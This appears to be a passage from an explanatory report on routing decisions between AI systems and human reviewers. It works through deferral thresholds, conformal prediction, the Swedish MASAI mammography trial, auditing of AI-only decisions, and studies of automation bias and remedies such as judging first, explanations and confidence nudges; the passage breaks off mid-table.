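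Higher stakes raise the threshold, but never above *h*. It is 0.75 when an error costs $100 and just under 0.95 when an error costs $1 million. If the AI is right about some kind of claim 97% of the time and the person is right 95% of the time, giving her the decision because the stakes are high makes an expensive mistake more likely. There may still be a legal reason to give her the decision, or her mistakes may do less harm than the AI's.

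The formula assumes that the person makes a fresh decision. If she reviews the AI's answer instead, the threshold becomes (*d* − *c*/*C*) / (*d* + *f*), where *d* is her catch rate and *f* is her false-override rate. The reviewer described earlier corrects half the wrong answers and wrongly changes 3% of the right ones, so her threshold is 0.48 / 0.53, or about 91%. If her time were free, the threshold would be her break-even point of 94.3%.

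This works only if *p* is the AI's real chance of being right. Suppose the AI's confidence is 95% on each of 1,000 claims, but it gets only 850 right. The insurer lets them all through and loses $150,000 to the 150 errors, when deferring all the claims would have cost $70,000. Underconfidence also wastes money. If the AI's confidence is 90% but it gets 980 of 1,000 right, the insurer spends $70,000 on deferral to avoid $20,000 in errors.

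An insurer that has checked the AI's calibration can replace each stated confidence level with the accuracy measured at that level. This accuracy can still mislead if it averages over different kinds of claim. If the AI is right on 95% of windscreen claims and 60% of flood claims at the same stated confidence, the insurer needs a separate figure for each kind.

### Risk–coverage curves

The insurer can also set the cut-off from its own records. It takes 1,000 past claims with known answers and sorts them from the AI's most confident decision to its least confident. For each possible cut-off, it works out the coverage (the share of claims the AI would decide) and the risk (the error rate among those claims). Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The next table adds the person's errors, assuming she is right on 95% of the claims she receives at every cut-off.

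| Coverage | AI errors | Risk | Person's errors | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | none | 50 | $70,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 1.0% | 40 | $58,000 |
| 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 30 | $50,000 |
| 60% | 22 | 3.7% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 80% | 52 | 6.5% | 10 | $66,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | $100,000 |

The costs at 40% and 60% coverage are equal because the AI is wrong on 14 of the 200 claims between those points, so its accuracy on them equals the 93% threshold. The curve depends only on the order of the claims, so it works even if the stated confidence is too high or too low throughout. If the curve is flat, the AI's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, and the insurer has to sort the claims by something else.

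The table assumes the person is always 95% accurate, which is doubtful because claims that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. If she were right on only 75% of the 200 claims where the AI was least confident, she would make 50 errors where the AI made 48, and the insurer would have spent $4,000 for slightly worse results.

### Learning to defer

A developer can deal with this by training the AI on the person's record as well as on the right answers. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced this approach as "learning to defer". It works like this:

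1. Collect past cases with the right answer and the answer a person gave.
2. Give the model two parts, a classifier that proposes an answer and a rejector that chooses whether the classifier or the person decides.
3. For each case, count the classifier's error if the rejector keeps the case, and the person's error if it passes the case on.
4. Adjust both parts to reduce the total.

Older methods gave the model the same penalty for every case it passed on, as if the person were equally good at all of them. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should also pass on fewer of that group's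 cases.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. A model that chooses among *K* answers gets a further option, "defer", and training minimises this penalty for each case:

−log P(right answer) − *m* × log P(defer), where *m* is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not

Training therefore always makes the right answer more likely, but it makes deferral more likely only on cases the person got right. The developer can also give the right answer less weight on those cases, so that a model with limited capacity learns mainly from the cases the person got wrong. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, the expert handles the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model trained without taking her into account has to fit both groups and fits neither, but one trained together with the rejector can specialise in the smaller group.

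The experiments behind these methods provide little evidence of how well they would work in real workplaces. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers. Mozannar and Sontag used mostly artificial experts, plus one modelled on labels that people had given to images. Researchers have since extended the method to several experts, but *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that many of the training formulas lack realizable consistency, which means that training may miss a perfect division of labour even when the model could represent one.

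An insurer would also need its staff's answers on every kind of claim, including those the AI will later decide itself, and would have to collect new answers when the team changes. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling data from many decision-makers, because people tend to make similar mistakes.

A person who chooses when to rely on an AI needs to know where it is weak, and this can be hard to teach. Experiments in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) used examples to teach online workers an AI's weak spots, but only about half learned the right lessons. Even workers with perfect lessons on the screen sometimes applied them wrongly. The AI was simulated and its weak spots were easier to understand than a real system's, so real systems would probably be harder to learn.

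### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives the person a shortlist in place of a single answer. The shortlist contains the right answer at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. In the most common version, the insurer would do the following:

1. Take 99 past claims that the developers did not use in training.
2. For each, record the probability that the AI gave to the right answer.
3. Sort these probabilities and find the tenth lowest.
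4. For each new claim, list every answer to which the AI gives at least that probability.

If new claims resemble the old ones, the right answer to a new claim is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off and a 90% chance of being on the list.

Suppose the tenth lowest probability is 30%. If the AI gives a new claim 92% for "pay", 5% for "reject" and 3% for "investigate", the list contains only "pay". If it gives 50%, 42% and 8%, the list contains "pay" and "reject", and the insurer can send the claim to a person to choose between them.

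However, the 90% is an average across all the lists. Half the claims might get longer lists that contain the right answer 98% of the time, while the other half get single answers that are right only 82% of the time. An insurer that automates the single answers would then have nearly twice the error rate it expected.

There is some evidence that these lists help people. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. People given conformal lists were more accurate than people given fixed-length lists with the same guarantee, perhaps because a varying length shows how uncertain the AI is. But the trial mainly compared two kinds of list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of how the lists compare with other displays of uncertainty,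 and that the theory does not specify how a person should best use a list.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested routing with radiologists and more than 105,000 women in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes, but many countries don't have enough radiologists. The trial used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second reading.

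Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, on a scale set so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region.

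The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to read the image before switching the marks on. The AI flagged the riskiest 1% separately, and the researchers told the radiologists to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

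*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) is a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. The researchers found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Two later papers report results for all the women. The detection and workload figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

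| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

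Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last round). Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

The trial's main measure was the interval-cancer rate. Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported that the rate was 12% lower with AI-supported screening, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate by more than 20%.

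Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). A later screening round may have found many of the other 65 anyway. Some might never have caused illness, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade growths that raise most concern about overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

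### What the radiologists contributed

The trial gives good evidence that radiologists rejected many of the AI's alarms. They recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI placed in the riskiest 1%. In the safety analysis, 2,875 women had a score of 10, but radiologists recalled 861 women in total. An AI working alone would presumably use a stricter cut-off than a score of 10, so these numbers don't measure exactly how many false alarms the radiologists prevented.

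The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show synergy. It also had no group with one radiologist and no AI, and none in which the AI allocated the readings but the radiologists couldn't see its scores. The extra cancers detected could therefore be due to the marks on the images, the second reading of risky cases or the effect of the scores on the radiologists.

The researchers intended the scores to make radiologists look harder at high-risk images and clear low-risk ones more readily. Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias in the results, because false alarms did not increase. But a radiologist who trusts a low score may also overlook a tumour, and the false-alarm rate does not measure that. The later interval-cancer results are more reassuring on this point, though Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still grow with time.

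Other trials kept the two judgements separate. In ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists did not see the AI's result, and any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a single reading plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from different software or from letting radiologists see the AI's information. MASAI used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists in one country, so another hospital can't assume the same gain.

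### Confident errors that never reach anyone

At least one radiologist read every image in MASAI, so a person could still catch a tumour that the AI had scored as low risk. In the safety analysis, radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, about one for every 5,000 readings. They also recalled 253 women in that group who did not have cancer. Reading these images is worthwhile only if finding one cancer justifies 5,000 readings and about 42 unnecessary recalls.

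Some researchers would have people stop reading such images. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that over 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews designs in which the AI clears between 20% and 70% of examinations alone. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI systems handled an average of 42.3% of images without a person, with a sensitivity of 97.8%. At that rate, the AI would report about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal images as normal. The same review puts radiologists' sensitivity between 53.6% and 95.5%, so people might miss more, but no confidence threshold would have sent those 22 images to a person.

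A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Among interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The upgrade helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Under MASAI's rule, the scans for over half the interval cancers would have been read only once. Not all of these were AI errors, because some tumours aren't visible on the scan.

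The remedy is to audit a random sample of the cases that the AI decided alone. The insurer might draw 300 such claims a month and have a person decide each one without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI were wrong on 1% of claims, a sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99³⁰⁰), so a clean sample is fairly strong evidence of an error rate below 1%. If the audit finds six errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.7% to 4.3%. If four of the six involve handwritten forms, the insurer can check more handwritten claims and, if the pattern holds, send them all to a person.

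The auditor also makes mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 99% of 1,000 yes-or-no claims and the auditor on 95%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 59 claims, and the AI will be wrong on only about ten of those. An insurer that counted every disagreement as an AI error would overestimate the AI's error rate almost sixfold, so someone else has to settle the disagreements.

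Random audits also work poorly for very rare errors. If one low-risk mammogram in 5,000 contains a cancer that a radiologist can find, a sample of 300 has about a 6% chance of including one. A screening programme can do better by checking the cancer registry for women diagnosed with cancer after a clear result. This is slow, and the MASAI researchers published their interval-cancer results three years after the last woman joined. They are also storing the trial's mammograms so they can test new versions of the AI against known outcomes without another long wait after each update. Gaube and colleagues divide this work in a hospital between a senior radiologist, who audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer, who watches for changes in the AI's performance.

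### When only the hard cases are left

If the AI keeps the easy claims, the reviewer gets the difficult ones, so her averages across all claims no longer apply. Suppose she is right on only 80% of the deferred claims, and each takes three times as long and costs $60. The threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74, so the AI should keep a claim it has an 85% chance of getting right. The insurer therefore needs to measure her accuracy on the claims she will receive.

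She may also get worse at judging ordinary claims. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which the rate at which doctors detected adenomas (growths that can become cancer) without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. This is weak evidence about deferral, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison and the AI helped doctors look for adenomas rather than selecting their patients.

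On the other hand, a queue of hard cases gives a reviewer more to find. In MASAI's safety analysis, one in 14 examinations with a score of 10 led to a cancer diagnosis. People have much less reason to stay alert when they are searching for something that turns up once in 5,000 images, so removing such low-risk images may improve their attention to the rest.

The insurer can keep some of both advantages by mixing the audit claims into the reviewer's queue without marking them. If she receives 200 deferred claims a day, adding 15 random ones would cost $300 at the ordinary rate and provide the claims for the monthly audit. They would also keep her in practice and stop her from assuming that every claim she sees was deferred by the AI. If she starts to get more of the ordinary claims wrong, her supervisor can give her a larger share of them for a while.

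## The final judgement: how reviewers miss errors and what helps

An insurer that sends the right claims to a reviewer has only given her the chance to correct the AI's errors. Correcting one takes four steps:

1. She notices that something may be wrong.
2. She investigates, for example by opening the customer's file.
3. She judges correctly what the answer should be.
4. She overrides the AI.

She has to succeed at every step, so her catch rate is the product of four success rates. Suppose she notices 70% of the AI's errors, investigates 80% of those, reaches the right answer in 75% of the cases she investigates, and overrides the AI in 90% of the cases she gets right. She corrects 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 of the errors, or about 38%. If the insurer made overriding so easy that she never failed at the last step, her catch rate would rise only to 42%. If she noticed every error, it would rise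 to 54%. An insurer should therefore find out where its reviewers lose the most errors before it pays for a remedy.

### What goes wrong at each step

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contradictory evidence. Time pressure and long runs of correct outputs can make both errors more likely at every step of the process.

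| Step | Automation bias | Time pressure | Rare errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | She looks only where the AI has flagged something | She skims | She expects the next output to be right too |
| Investigate | She looks for evidence that fits the AI's answer | She leaves the file unopened | Checking seems wasteful because it usually finds nothing |
| Judge | She doubts her own reading | She falls back on the AI's answer | Experience has taught her that the AI is usually right |
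| Override | Agreeing feels safer than overruling | She avoids the extra paperwork | She has little practice in overruling |

The evidence for some of these entries is indirect. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, summarising earlier research, reports that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time limits make automation bias more likely. But several of the experiments below show that people also miss errors when they have plenty of time.

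Rare errors have a less obvious effect on the third step. Suppose a reviewer is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and her errors are independent of the AI's. The next table compares her with a good AI and a poor one over 1,000 cases.

| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 760 | 480 |
| Only the AI right | 190 | 120 |
| Only the reviewer right | 40 | 320 |
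| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Disagreements | 230 | 440 |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 83% | 27% |

A reviewer who defers to the good AI at every disagreement ends up 95% accurate, compared with 80% alone, but she catches none of its errors. If the AI's accuracy then falls to 60% and she keeps deferring, she will be 20 percentage points less accurate than if she had ignored it. Deferring can therefore be sensible at first and become harmful when the AI gets worse, so the reviewer needs some way to find out that it has.

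### Experts who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Sánchez counts simulated reading experiments as signals that need confirmation. This one is now mainly of historical interest because the suggestions did not come from a current screening system.

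A more recent trial, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

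Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning at an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only half the cases in the flawed-advice group contained errors, so the loss in those cases was presumably about twice the average. The physicians had over 12 minutes per case and were free to ignore the chatbot, though NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

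The preprint attributes the whole 14-point difference to automation bias, which goes further than the design allows. The comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases, so part of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Only a third group, working without the chatbot, could separate the two. The result does show that a course on AI and the freedom to ignore the chatbot did not make flawed advice harmless.

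### A diagnostic system that deteriorates

Both of those experiments mixed right and wrong advice throughout. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether people notice when a good system starts to malfunction. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that the instructions described as 96% accurate.

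The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI, so they overturned more of its right answers than its wrong ones. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so the participants caught 58% of its errors, while tossing a coin would have caught about half. With only two possible answers, anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100%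 by choosing the opposite of its suggestion.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability without a prompt. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it getting less reliable. The failure was therefore partly at the first step, but some participants also failed at the third. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of these unaided answers stayed about the same throughout, but participants' confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

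The task was harder than ordinary practice in some ways, because participants couldn't examine the patient or look at other test results, and almost half had no professional experience. It was easier in other ways, because a real system may deteriorate slowly or in only one group of patients, and a doctor on a busy ward has other things to think about. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, but half the participants' unaided accuracy stayed steady, which counts against that.

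### Physicians who see what happens to every patient

People might correct a bad AI if they could see the results of following it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians in two online experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

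| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
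| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |

In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about ten fewer "lowly sensitive" patients than "highly sensitive" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about five patients therefore stayed ill because of a meaningless label. In the second experiment, physicians rated a useless drug as moderately effective, and more effective in the group the AI had favoured.

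Following the label also hid the evidence against it. A physician in the second experiment gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and roughly 16 of them recovered. Only the seven or so untreated patients could show her that people recovered just as often without the drug. A hospital that acts on every alarm has the same problem, because its staff seldom learn what would have happened if they had done nothing.

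The physicians had no other information about the patients, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or proven, so it was reasonable to trust the labels at first. Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to real clinics. The physicians' opinions of AI did not significantly affect how far they followed the labels. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among internet users without presenting the labels as the work of an AI, so people may be slow to question labels from any source, not just from AI.

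### The call screeners who did better

The main evidence on the other side comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When a caller reports possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records. If the predicted risk that a child would be taken into care was high enough, the tool showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

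The county later discovered that some scores were wrong. A fault in the database queries had returned zeros for facts that were in the records, such as a family's earlier contact with welfare services. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 cases, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

Workers changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. They still investigated about 45% of cases, but more of these were cases the tool rated as high risk. They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those given the label by mistake.

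The clearest result is that workers were more likely to send a case for investigation when its displayed score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they sent for investigation led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

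These figures are less impressive as catch rates. Workers rejected 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels, while participants in the last block of the heart-sound experiment caught 58% of wrong answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a case that didn't deserve a "mandatory" label might still have deserved an investigation. The workers also rejected up to a third of the correct labels, so they were only moderately good at telling right labels from wrong ones. They showed no clear ability to spot scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

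### What the screeners knew

The screeners had information that the fault didn't affect. They had heard the call or read what the caller said, and they could open the county's records themselves. When the tool wrongly counted a family's previous contacts as zero, the real number was still in the file. This may also explain why they handled underestimates better, since an earlier report of neglect is easier to notice than the absence of one.

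The physicians in the other experiments had much less information. In the heart-sound experiment, they had the recording, its location on the chest, and the patient's age group and sex. In the drug experiments, they had a label and a series of recoveries. The physicians who received flawed chatbot advice could consult other resources, so access to information doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

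The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They knew how to read a file without a score, and knew that the score was only one of several considerations. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after the tool's introduction will do as well, but they can't tell from their data. Because they studied past events rather than a planned experiment, they also can't show which of these advantages mattered most.

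The tool also showed only a number, without the facts behind it. If the screen had displayed "previous contacts: 0", a worker might have spotted the fault, or she might have believed the zero and left the file unopened. The workers compensated for many of the wrong scores, but the study does not report that they worked out the tool was faulty. They may not have noticed the errors at all, since a worker who forms her own view from the call and the file will sometimes contradict a wrong score without giving the score much thought.

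An organisation can copy some of this by giving reviewers direct access to the original records and making sure that the AI and the reviewer don't both depend on the same faulty input. A claims reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of a claim can't tell that the summary left out a previous accident.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If independent judgement protected the screeners, an obvious remedy is to make every reviewer record her own answer before she sees the AI's. A study in *Nature Medicine* supports the idea. It tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary-care physicians, on diagnosing skin conditions with an AI. People deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account published by the lead researcher's department, Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI). Physicians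 did too, particularly when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

The heart-sound experiment also tested having people judge before seeing the AI's answer, and found no overall benefit. When the AI was wrong every time, participants who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and with 24 people in each group the size of the gap is uncertain. The result is still strong enough to rule out treating "judge first" as a dependable safeguard. In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians also scored slightly higher when the AI went first.

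What happens after the first answer may explain why these results differ. Judging first helps a reviewer at the first two steps, because she has to examine the case herself, but it doesn't help at the third if she then gives up her answer. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, every participant who had judged correctly saw an AI answer that contradicted hers, so any of them who switched went from right to wrong. Repeated contradiction might even have lowered their confidence more than seeing the AI's answer first would have.

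Reviewers' first answers are valuable to the organisation even if the reviewers abandon them. In the earlier example, the reviewer disagrees with the good AI in about 23 of every 100 cases and with the poor one in about 44. A supervisor who counted disagreements would see such a jump within a week or two, even if no individual reviewer noticed it. She wouldn't know whether the AI or the reviewers had changed, but she would have reason to investigate. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than doctors to detect malfunctions because they can monitor many cases at once.

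A hospital could also stop the reviewer from quietly replacing her first answer. If she and the AI disagree about something serious, a second person could decide, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. Both this step and judging first take time. If the AI is accurate, most disagreements will be the reviewer's mistakes, so it makes sense to reserve the procedure for decisions where an error does a lot of harm.

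### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer at the third step by letting her check whether the AI's reasons are sound, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the skin-diagnosis study, explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, the AI would have to be right more than about 62% of the time for such advice to help laypeople on average. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The study's lead researcher, Orson Xu, suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while novices may treat it as part of the evidence.

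The format of the explanation can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 published cases with images. One group had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy.

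Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only weakly. The step-by-step advice was right in 16 of the 20 cases and the single diagnosis in 15, so part of the advantage came from better advice. When the advice was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the single diagnosis, so on that measure the reasoning did not help them reject errors.

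The researchers also ran an analysis limited to cases that the AI got equally right or equally wrong in every format, and found no significant effect of step-by-step reasoning. This is a weak test because it leaves out the cases where the formats differed most. A separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning may have made radiologists more willing to accept good advice, which would improve their average accuracy without making them better at catching mistakes.

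Doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. But when the first diagnosis on the AI's list of five was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases. A reviewer who sees several alternatives with reasons may conclude that somebody has already compared them.

An organisation that is considering showing explanations to reviewers should test them separately on wrong outputs. It could give one group of reviewers 40 wrong outputs with explanations, give another group the same outputs without them, and compare the catch rates. An explanation that points to something the reviewer can check, such as a line in a contract, is probably more useful than a fluent argument. The reviewer still has to read the line, though. In the dermatology trial described earlier, most physicians who switched to a wrong answer had judged that a citation supported it.

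### Training and experience

The trial with flawed chatbot advice doesn't show whether its 20-hour course helped, because every physician had taken it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial, with 60 physicians, all of whom had also received training. To test a course, researchers would have to assign people to it at random, then compare how many errors each group caught and how many right answers each group changed to wrong ones. The second measure is important because a course that only teaches suspicion would increase both.

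The evidence on professional experience is mixed. Experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better in the skin-diagnosis study and the mammography experiment, although even the most experienced group in the mammography experiment lost almost half its accuracy. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment. This may depend on whether the doctors do the task often. The heart-sound participants rated their own ability to interpret heart sounds as middling on average, and only 11% of them worked in cardiology. A hospital that wants to rely on seniority should check that its senior staff are good at the specific task.

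### The nudge trial

General warnings about AI apply equally to every case, so they don't help a reviewer decide which output to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested case-specific warnings. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation.

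Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies, because the trial assigned the ratings at random and included errors that physicians had to catch. But the interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small.

The traffic light gave physicians new information, so it was more than the gentle reminder to pay attention that the word "nudge" suggests. The researchers produced it by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. A physician who saw a red light was in effect getting a second opinion from three other AIs. The trial had no group that saw only the benchmark figure or only the traffic light, so it can't show how much each contributed.

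The result may also be too optimistic for everyday use. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may detect such errors more easily than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself. If several models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong answer, and the physician may then look less carefully than she would without it. The benchmark figure poses a similar risk if the system later gets worse, as happened with the "96% accurate" AI in the heart-sound experiment.

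A company can test the idea cheaply by running a few hundred past cases with known answers through the rating models and counting how many of the AI's errors get a green light. If most get a red light, the ratings might work better as a filter that decides which cases reach the reviewer.

### Finding out the right answer afterwards

Reviewers might learn when to trust an AI if they found out after each case who had been right, but most experiments don't give them this feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Only ten of the 74 gave participants the right answers.

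Human-AI teams tended to do better in studies with feedback. They outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.12 standard deviations with feedback, and fell short by 0.17 without it. This evidence is tentative because the 95% range for the difference between those two results runs from just below zero to 0.69. The evidence is stronger for studies in which the AI explained its answers.

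| | Effects | Team compared with the better of the two alone | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
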